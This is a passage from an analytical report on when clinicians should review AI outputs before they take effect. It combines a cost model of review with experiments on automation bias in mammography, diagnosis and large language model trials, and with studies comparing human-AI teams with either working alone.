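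Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers first consider how a level of automation affects the person's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. If errors would be serious, they favour automating the choice of action less, although the computer may still gather and analyse information by itself. They make an exception for emergencies in which a person would have no time to respond. High stakes can therefore favour less automation while time pressure favours more, and many clinical decisions involve both.

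### A simple model of prior review

The following model, developed for this report, compares letting an AI output take effect immediately with having a clinician review it first. All values are illustrative, and all losses are in the same arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of AI outputs that are wrong | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if a wrong output takes effect | 1,000 |
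| s | Share of that loss that the care team later recovers | 0.9 or 0 |
| c | Catch rate | 0.5 |
| f | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns | 0.01 |
| M | Loss from overturning a correct output | 100 |
| k | Cost of one review, including the delay | 2 |

Prior review pays when

p × c × L × (1 − s) > (1 − p) × f × M + k

The left side is the loss that review prevents per case. Review prevents a loss only when the output is wrong (p) and the reviewer catches the error (c), and it prevents only the part that could not have been recovered later. The right side is the harm the reviewer does per case by overturning correct outputs, plus her time and the delay.

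With these values, the right side is 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 + 2 = 2.98. If the care team can later recover 90% of the loss, review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1, which is less than 2.98, so it isn't worthwhile. If the loss is permanent, review saves 10 with the same stakes, error rate and reviewer, and is clearly worthwhile. Review breaks even when about 70% of the loss is recoverable.

Stakes (L) and reversibility (s) enter the model only as the product L × (1 − s). A risk scale based on L alone can therefore rank decisions in the wrong order. For example, a permanent loss of 200 justifies twice as much spending on review as a loss of 1,000 that is 90% recoverable.

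The model also gives thresholds for the error rate. Prior review of the irreversible decision is worthwhile once the software is wrong in more than 0.6% of cases, compared with 5.9% for the mostly reversible one. As with diagnostic tests, there is also an upper threshold. It is about 16% for the irreversible decision if setting aside a correct output always causes a loss of 100 and setting aside a wrong one causes no loss. Above that error rate, the hospital would do better to ignore the software than to review its output.

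The catch rate is the least certain of these values, and the next section describes experiments that estimate it. The table shows how much review saves per case at different catch rates, for comparison with its cost of 2.98.

| Catch rate | Nothing recoverable | Half recoverable | 90% recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 8 | 1.6 |
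| 1.0 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

A reviewer who catches every error isn't worth her cost when 90% of the loss is recoverable, but one who catches only one error in five is barely worth hers when none of it is. A better check usually takes longer, so the cost of review would rise with the catch rate. If a longer review raised the catch rate from 0.2 to 0.8, it would save another 12 units per case for the irreversible decision but only 1.2 for the mostly reversible one. Reversibility therefore affects how long a review should take as well as whether to have one.

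### Assumptions behind the model

The model treats s as a property of the error, but it depends heavily on whether anyone notices the error. Suppose a doctor can undo 90% of the harm from a wrong dose if somebody spots it within a week, and none of the harm after that. If somebody spots only half of such errors in time, s is 0.45 and prior review saves 5.5, which makes it worthwhile after all. A hospital could instead spend money on noticing errors sooner, by phoning patients or repeating blood tests. Such monitoring is an alternative to prior review only if it reveals the harm while someone can still treat it.

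The formula also assumes that the errors a reviewer catches are no more recoverable than the ones she misses, which is doubtful. A tenfold overdose is easy to spot on the screen, but a pharmacist might well have stopped it anyway. If most of the errors the reviewer catches are of this kind, the formula overstates the benefit of her review.

The model handles overturned outputs more simply. It has no separate term for how much of M the team can recover, so M must represent the loss that remains after any recovery. It also assumes that the hospital knows p, that costs are additive, and that a caught error does no harm.

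High stakes alone don't favour human judgement, either. With p at 2% and c at 0.5, wrong outputs still take effect in 1% of cases after review. If a clinician deciding without the software would be wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewed software would do better, and a larger L would widen the gap. Human-in-command needs some other justification, such as software that is less accurate than the clinician for that kind of decision, an error rate that nobody can measure, or a question that the software can't answer because it concerns what the patient wants.

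### When waiting does the harm

In the model, delay is part of k, so it applies to every patient whose output waits for review. With the values above, review benefits only one patient in 100, because the output must be wrong and the reviewer must notice. For the irreversible decision, review stops being worthwhile if the delay adds an average of about seven units of harm per patient, which is less than 1% of the loss from an error.

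Acting and waiting can also differ in how reversible they are. The patient's condition while the output waits for a clinician matters most.

| Decision | If the AI output is wrong and takes effect | If it is correct and has to wait | Safer state during review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a repeat prescription | Usually recoverable for a stable, low-risk drug | The patient may run out of tablets | A few days' extra supply |
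| Clear a woman after a screening mammogram | A cancer grows unnoticed, perhaps until the next round | Her letter comes a few days late | No letter yet |
| Start antibiotics for suspected sepsis | Side effects, and some added antibiotic resistance | Possible organ damage or death | Treatment under way |
| Withdraw life support | Death | More days of treatment the patient may not want | Treatment continues |

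These decisions are reasoned illustrations of the model, with invented figures unless the text gives a source.

### A repeat prescription

A man has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for six years, and his prescription is due for renewal. If 2% of automatic renewals are wrong, each wrong one causes a loss of 100 units, and the clinic can later recover 90% of that loss, the expected loss is 0.2 units per renewal. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves an average of 0.1 units per renewal, but her time alone is worth 2 units. The clinic would do better to let the renewals through and check a sample afterwards. Utah is piloting autonomous prescription renewal, which is the subject of one of the articles Yu cites.

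*From Algorithm to Bedside* puts autonomous prescribing in its "red zone" of uses to avoid without formal evidence and governance. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* divides medication tasks more finely. It keeps a human in the loop for starting a drug or adjusting its dose, but lets software flag a missed follow-up appointment automatically if the action is logged and a clinician can override it. It also recommends changing a task's risk level with the patient's condition, so that even booking a visit counts as riskier if the patient has recently had low blood pressure. Renewing a prescription unchanged falls somewhere between adjusting a dose and flagging a missed appointment, so a blanket rule about "prescribing" probably covers too much.

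Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, describe a hypothetical patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. An AI agent, following a protocol that clinicians have approved, postpones the test, continues the drug, reports that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step may be defensible. But if closing the task removes the only reminder and nobody is responsible for the postponed test, his blood could become dangerously thin without anyone finding out.

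Liu and Liu use this case to distinguish the reversibility of an action from the recoverability of a course of care. A doctor could change the warfarin dose on any day, so the agent took no irreversible action. But recovery also requires that the patient's body can recover, that someone can reach and treat him in time, and that the available information is good enough to show that something is wrong. In the model's terms, s fell while the agent carried out steps that each looked harmless.

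Liu and Liu's remedy is to reduce the agent's authority as the chance of correction shrinks. A separate supervisory system would track the overdue test. If the deadline came too close, it would stop the agent from postponing the test again or changing the dose, but let it keep trying to contact the patient. A clinician would then have to take over the case and accept responsibility for it. This moves the clinician from on the loop to in the loop partway through the patient's care, which a fixed assignment of roles doesn't allow. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their proposal is conceptual and that nobody has tested whether it makes care safer.

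### A screening recall

In breast screening, software may recommend recalling a woman for more tests or clearing her. A needless recall causes worry, further imaging and sometimes a biopsy, but the tests usually correct the mistake. The clinic could reverse a wrong all-clear by phoning her at any time, but nobody knows about the error until she finds a lump or comes back for her next screening.

This doesn't settle whether a radiologist should read every scan that the software clears. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, one of the 892 that the software left unflagged showed cancer. With p at 1 in 892 and the model's values for c, f, M and k, prior review is worthwhile only if the harm from a missed cancer, after any later recovery, exceeds about 5,350 units. If k represents one reading of 69 seconds, the mean in the English data, that threshold equals about 51 hours of a radiologist's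 time.

Many people would think a missed cancer is worse than that, at least if the delay changes the outcome. But cancers are also harder to notice when they are rare. If the radiologist caught only a quarter of the cancers the software missed, the break-even figure would double to about 103 hours. Unlike the label "high-risk", this calculation gives a screening programme something specific to debate.

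Of the 108 flagged scans in the example, 99 showed no cancer, so a radiologist who reviews them before the clinic sends any letters could spare many women a recall. But she might dismiss one of the nine real cancers, and the value of her review depends largely on how rarely she does that.

### Antibiotics for suspected sepsis

Suppose software in an emergency department recommends for or against antibiotics for patients with fever. A patient in septic shock can deteriorate within hours, and later treatment may not undo the damage. A first dose given to someone without sepsis usually does little lasting harm, although allergic reactions can be serious and its contribution to antibiotic resistance is permanent.

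Suppose an unneeded first dose causes 10 units of harm and wrongly refusing treatment to a patient with sepsis causes 400, both counted after any later recovery. Waiting for a physician adds an average of 5 units of harm for each patient with sepsis, and each review takes physician time valued at 2 units. Suppose also that 70% of the software's recommendations to treat are false alarms, and that the physician recognises 80% of these but wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct recommendations.

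Prior review then saves 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 units per alert by avoiding unneeded doses. It loses 0.3 × 0.05 × 400 = 6 units to wrongly dismissed sepsis, 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to delay and 2 to time, or 9.5 in total. A protocol in which a nurse checks for allergies and gives the first dose while the physician is on her way would be better. The physician can stop the antibiotics a few hours later, when she has blood results and has seen how the patient is doing.

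This conclusion depends on the share of alerts that are false. If more than about 82% were false, reviewing alerts before giving the dose would be better, because the department would otherwise give too many unneeded doses for each patient with sepsis it treated.

The opposite output, "no antibiotics", needs its own calculation. Suppose it is wrong for 2% of patients and a physician would catch half of these errors before the patients went home. Her review saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 400 = 4 units. If she also gives an unneeded dose to 10% of the patients whom the software correctly cleared, the drawbacks of review total 0.98 × 0.1 × 10 + 2 = 2.98 units, so it is narrowly worthwhile. Prior review is therefore worthwhile for one recommendation and harmful for the other, even with the same patients and software, and a scheme that assigns a single role for sepsis can't reflect this difference.

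Slow review is a bigger problem where clinicians are scarce. Liu and Liu point out that restricting an AI agent can cause harm if patients have no timely access to a clinician, because the realistic alternative may be no care. They don't think scarcity justifies unrestricted autonomy. Scarcity raises k, but it also lowers s, because there may be nobody to treat the patient after an error. The model can therefore support either arrangement, depending on which effect is larger. Yu warns that extensive disclosure and choice about AI during the consent process could also delay treatment in a life-threatening emergency.

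### Withdrawal of life support

Here, acting on a recommendation to withdraw treatment is irreversible, while review usually means that treatment continues a little longer. The argument for keeping options open applies fully as long as the doctors are still learning about the patient's prognosis.

Suppose a woman is unconscious after a cardiac arrest and has a 10% chance of a recovery that she would value at 100 units. A full course of intensive care would impose burdens worth 20 units, 3 of them in the first three days. If her doctors had to choose now between the full course and withdrawal, the expected value of treatment would be 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, and withdrawal would seem better. But suppose three more days would show for certain whether she will recover. Her doctors could then treat her for three days and continue only if the signs were good. The expected value of this plan is 0.1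 × (100 − 17) − 3 = 5.3, so waiting is better, but only because the doctors can act on what they learn.

If waiting could not make her prognosis any clearer, those three days would only prolong treatment she might not have wanted. Continuing treatment is easier to reverse than stopping it, but the burden of each extra day cannot be undone.

Withdrawal also makes the software's error rate hard to measure. If the software predicts that a patient won't recover, her doctors withdraw treatment and she dies, the prediction is recorded as correct even if she would have recovered with treatment. A later version trained on those records would learn to make the same prediction for similar patients. The hospital then has no reliable value of p to put into the model, and a physician reviewing the prediction has never seen the cases in which it was wrong. This is a stronger reason for human-in-command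 than the size of the stakes.

### Values, accountability and repeated errors

A single scale of losses hides disagreement about what counts as a loss. *The threshold model revisited* makes this criticism of the original treatment threshold, which didn't explicitly include the decision-maker's values. One woman may fear a missed cancer far more than three needless biopsies, while another may feel the opposite. In the life-support example, the 100 units have to be based on the patient's own view of the life she would return to, perhaps as reported by her family. The review model can show how much this judgement matters but can't supply it. Nixon and colleagues' version of the threshold may be more practical at the bedside, because the decision-maker only has to judge whether one mistake is more than a given number of times worse than the other.

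The same paper warns that the threshold formula counts bad outcomes twice if the definition of the disease already includes the outcomes that treatment should prevent. A hospital could similarly count recovery twice if it estimated L from final patient outcomes, which already include any recovery, and then multiplied by (1 − s).

The model also does not include responsibility for errors. A hospital might reasonably require a doctor to decide even where automatic action comes out ahead in the calculation, because a harmed patient wants an explanation from someone with the authority to give it. This requirement would apply at any catch rate, although a doctor who only signs hundreds of outputs a day could hardly explain much.

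Finally, the model adds up cases as if their errors were unrelated, but software can repeat one mistake across thousands of patients. If a clinic's software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and gets 2% wrong, the clinic has 200 errors a month. Unrelated errors may come to light one at a time, and a pharmacist can fix each of them. But if one faulty update causes all 200, and the clinic can call back only 50 patients a month, many patients will wait for months and the clinic can't reverse every error in time, even though it could have reversed any one of them alone.

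Liu and Liu warn that incident reports may miss shared defects of this kind, and that comparing a system with its own past performance can't reveal a defect it had from the start. Where feasible, they would compare the system's patients with similar patients managed without it. They would restrict or suspend the system if a persistent harmful pattern appeared, even before anyone had proved the cause.

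## Experiments in which clinicians check wrong AI outputs

Verification protects patients only from the AI errors that reviewers catch. Hospital records rarely show what share of errors reviewers catch, because a missed error usually looks like a correct result. Researchers therefore measure this share in experiments. They choose cases with known diagnoses, show clinicians a mix of right and wrong AI outputs, and count how many of the wrong ones the clinicians correct.

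A catch rate means little without a comparison with unaided work. If a radiologist finds 40% of the cancers that the software missed but would have found 70% of them by herself, seeing the software's output has made her worse at finding them.

### Planted errors in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, set the benchmark for later work. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. A suggested category appeared with each mammogram. The radiologists believed that it came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had made up the system. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical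 reasoning, reports how often each group chose the correct category:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. On average, an inexperienced reader corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions, and a very experienced reader corrected five or six. Readers had a suggestion on the screen in both columns. Right suggestions probably raised their scores and wrong ones lowered them, so their unaided accuracy probably lies between the two columns.

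Sánchez considers the experiment good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. No patient's treatment depended on the readings, and 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than a system in clinical use would have.

It isn't clear which way these features bias the result. Readers who often see odd suggestions should become suspicious, so frequent errors could inflate the catch rate. The low-prevalence effect also suggests that people would miss more errors if errors were rarer. On the other hand, a radiologist may try harder when a real woman could have cancer. The catch rate also depends on whether researchers plant blunders that any specialist would notice or suggestions that are only slightly off.

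### Errors that a real system made

*Automation bias in action*, a newer mammography experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used the mistakes of a commercial product, Lunit. It recruited 10 readers from the English screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The software had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14, so it was wrong in almost half.

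AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is better evidence of harm than the gap in Dratsch and colleagues' results, because the same people read the same images both times.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Without AI, the readers correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy women whose mammograms the software had marked. When they could see the marks, they cleared 39%. The software had evidently marked images that also looked suspicious to people. On one of these mammograms, six of the 10 readers marked a false positive when working alone, but only two did with the software, which showed suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. These low scores may have reassured the readers.

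Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. That seems sensible, although the readers still didn't dismiss most of the false alarms. The readers may also simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The AI round always came second, so the experiment can't fully separate the software's effect from that of a second reading.

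Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Each fixation was about 0.02 seconds shorter with AI. These differences are small compared with the fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at many of the cancers and judged them harmless.

Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 scans, with and without AI. For scans in which the software marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced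 readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the last result doesn't show that experts are unaffected by AI errors.

This result may differ from Dratsch and colleagues' partly because the AI's output took a different form. A reader can check a mark on an artery by looking closely at that spot, but to check a category assigned to a whole mammogram, she would have to assess the mammogram again from the start. Sánchez hypothesises that a similar difference explains why AI has helped more with detecting things in images than with open-ended diagnosis.

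### Deliberately biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a systematically biased AI model. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations based on the patient's images and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician received nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to set a baseline, and six with AI predictions.

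Jabbour and colleagues found that standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. If these two effects are typical, using the AI would lower a hospital's overall diagnostic accuracy once more than about 28% of the predictions were biased.

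These figures measure accuracy across three diagnoses for each patient, so they don't show how often clinicians caught the AI's errors. A clinician misled about pneumonia could still be right about heart failure. The figures do show that clinicians did worse with bad predictions than with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy well below the baseline.

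### Explanations from a language model

Large language models can give a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of that argument affects radiologists' accuracy. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz in their own words. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One randomly assigned group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The wrong answers were GPT-4's own errors, not ones planted by the researchers.

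Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their counts of followed advice give this conclusion little support, because seeing the reasoning didn't help radiologists reject more of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis without the reasoning followed it 25.0% of the time when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't.

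The gain seems to come largely from GPT-4 being right slightly more often and from radiologists following its right answers slightly more often. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when prompted to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed its right answers 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning, instead of 81% to 90%. In the cases where GPT-4's output was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage, although a regression that adjusted for correctness still favoured it.

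The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and radiologists followed it 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80.0% when the explanation was also wrong. In three of the seven cases, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages radiologists from thinking of other diagnoses. That may be true, but the formats also produced different mistakes, and with only four to seven wrong cases per format, a few especially plausible errors could account for much of the difference.

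These results also make reviewers look better than Dratsch and colleagues' figures do. Radiologists who rejected GPT-4's diagnosis could still write down another wrong one, so the share of wrong diagnoses they rejected is an upper limit on the catch rate.

### Physicians trained to use AI

Training should help clinicians reject bad AI advice if they follow it because they don't understand AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial with physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers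 had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning in the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with the error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed one.

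These averages combine cases with good and bad recommendations, so they understate the effect of a bad one. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the group given flawed advice on the other three must have got only about 62% of those right to average 76.1% overall. The catch rate was probably even lower among participants who read the wrong advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

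As Sánchez points out, every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or no worse. The trial shows only that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the problem.

### Remedies

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested some remedies in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Qazi's group has since tested a version of the first idea.

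In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

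This remedy has the most encouraging result here, but the test probably favoured it. The researchers wrote the errors, and a different language model may easily spot a mistake that no language model made. Models trained on similar text could well make the same mistakes, and a wrong recommendation would then get a green light. The overall score also doesn't distinguish between physicians catching more errors and making better use of good advice. A trial that used the models' own errors and scored right and wrong advice separately would answer both questions.

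The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Besides the results from Jabbour and Spitzer, the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. Explanations may even have made people worse at detecting a model's mistakes in earlier work cited in the introduction to *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*.

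Having the clinician decide first is a more direct remedy, because she can't copy an answer she hasn't seen. Liu, Han and colleagues describe a supervision method in which trainees must state their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. None of the four randomised trials above varied the order, but Taib and colleagues' results suggest how much it could help. Readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed. If they had recorded those findings and kept to them after seeing the software's output, they would have caught 71% of these cancers instead of 39%.

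Clinicians don't always keep to their first judgement, though. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a study from Milan in which radiologists received deliberately wrong AI recommendations for mammograms and followed them in about a third of cases. The study measured how often they changed their decisions, so they had apparently formed a view beforehand. Having clinicians judge first also requires a complete unaided reading, and it may lead them to dismiss good advice they receive afterwards.

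A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Two reviewers who each catch 39% of the software's missed cancers would together catch 63% if their successes were independent. That would require the second reviewer to work without seeing the first one's opinion. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

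| Remedy | Effect on wrong advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer) | Radiologists rejected 70% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 69–75% for a bare diagnosis | Three times as much text; they rejected 6–9% of right diagnoses, compared with 10–19% |
| List of five diagnoses (Spitzer) | They rejected only 20–37% | Three times as much text; they rejected 12–25% of right diagnoses |
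| Image-based explanations (Jabbour) | No protection from biased predictions | Time to read them |
| Accuracy rating and traffic light (Qazi) | Overall score rose by 7.6 points | Ratings from three more models for every case; possible rejection of good advice |
| AI training (Qazi) | Trained physicians still scored 14 points lower with flawed advice; no untrained group for comparison | 20 hours per physician |
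| Clinician-first order (calculated from Taib) | Up to 71% caught instead of 39% | A full unaided reading of every case |
| Second independent reviewer (calculated) | Between 39% and 63% caught | Twice the reading time, and more correct outputs overturned |

If each of two reviewers wrongly overturns 5% of correct outputs and either can overturn an output alone, together they could overturn almost 10%. A hospital could send their disagreements to a third person, but that takes even more time.

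In the comparison, remedies that give the clinician independent evidence, such as her own earlier reading or another reviewer's opinion, look better than those that give her more material from the system she is checking. The traffic light fits this pattern because its ratings came from other models. However, the two remedies with the strongest theoretical support are also the most expensive, and their figures in the table are calculations.

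### What the catch rates mean for high-risk diagnosis

In the experiments that counted corrected answers, inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study caught the fewest errors, about 20%, and very experienced readers who saw false aneurysm marks caught the most, 63%. Radiologists rejected up to 75% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, but some may have substituted another wrong diagnosis. No group came close to catching every error, even though errors were far more frequent than in practice and participants often knew that researchers were studying their use of AI.

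In Taib and colleagues' study, readers found little more than half as many of the cancers that the software missed when they used AI as when they read without it. Their checking was therefore weakest against missed disease, the danger that Olawade and colleagues recommend verification to guard against.

Verification can still be a good choice if the software marks enough of the cancers. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80% of cancers. With AI, she confirms 95% of the cancers that the software marks and finds 39% of those it misses. Together they find about 89% of cancers if the software marks 90% of them, but only about 78% if it marks 70%. The software has to mark about 73% for them to match the 80% she finds alone.

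That requirement depends heavily on the catch rate. If she still found 71% of the cancers that the software missed, she would match her unaided performance with software that marked only 38% of cancers. If she found 20% of the missed cancers, the software would have to mark 80%. A weak reviewer therefore needs very good software, and a hospital can't use human review as a reason to accept a less accurate product.

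Review is also worth keeping where errors are irreversible, even if the catch rate is low, since in the review model a reviewer who caught one error in five was worth her cost. But the hospital should plan for the errors she will miss. If the software marks 90% of cancers and the radiologist catches 39% of those it misses, about 61 in every 1,000 cancers go unflagged by either, and she dismisses about 45 more that the software marked. The hospital could reduce the first number with better software or by having the images read before the AI output appears. The second depends on how she treats correct marks, so a test of reviewers has to include cancers the software marks as well as cancers it misses.

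## Experiments in which clinicians decide with AI advice

The obvious test of augmentation is whether the clinician decides better with the AI's advice than without it. Olawade and colleagues make a stronger claim, that human-AI combinations consistently do better than either the clinician or the AI alone. Testing this requires measuring the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases.

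Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis in 70% of cases alone and in 80% with software, and the software alone is right in 90%. The software helps her, but her involvement makes the final diagnoses less accurate than the software's own. If law or safety rules out letting the software decide alone, only the comparison between the doctor with and without software matters in practice. Otherwise, a hospital also needs to compare the doctor using software with the software alone.

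### Comparing the combination with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well humans alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Participants included doctors, students and online workers. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The combinations beat humans alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This second baseline is slightly too high, because chance inflates the higher of two measured scores.

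The result depended heavily on whether humans or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when humans were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The further the AI's accuracy exceeds the doctor's, the harder it may be for her to improve on its decisions. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and the software in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 56% of cases, only the software in 24%, only the doctor in 14%, and neither in 6%. If the doctor could always tell which of them was right, together they would reach 94%. But always following the software would give the right answer in 63% of the cases where exactly one of them is right, so she has to choose correctly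 more often than that to do better than the software alone. If the software is right in 90% of cases, that threshold rises to 79%.

Two tasks from an experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues fit this account. The AI was 73% accurate at both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Assuming that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, participants chose correctly in about 60% of the cases where their own judgment and the AI's differed on hotel reviews, and in about 86% of such cases on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

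Results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of human or AI alone at choosing between fixed options. They did better on average at creating content, but that estimate was too uncertain to establish a gain. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports such a gain in medical writing. Healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care, and an estimated 85% of the AI drafts revised by physicians scored 4 or higher, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% by AI alone.

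Reviews limited to healthcare are similarly mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, found that most studies reported benefits for human-AI teams, usually in short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone less often than expected. It is therefore too strong to claim that teams consistently outperform both, at least for decisions. There is much more support for the claim that clinicians usually do better with AI than without it.

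### Two trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known medical trial of this kind. Fifty physicians worked through written cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 could have raised scores moderately or lowered them slightly. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%, although that comparison was exploratory.

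The physicians evidently left much of GPT-4's advantage unused. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians lacked skill in prompting it. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing findings for and against each one, and only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A language model can easily produce a complete list, while a physician may write down only the findings she thinks matter. The gap of 16 percentage points between the physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone may therefore overstate how many more patients GPT-4 would have diagnosed correctly.

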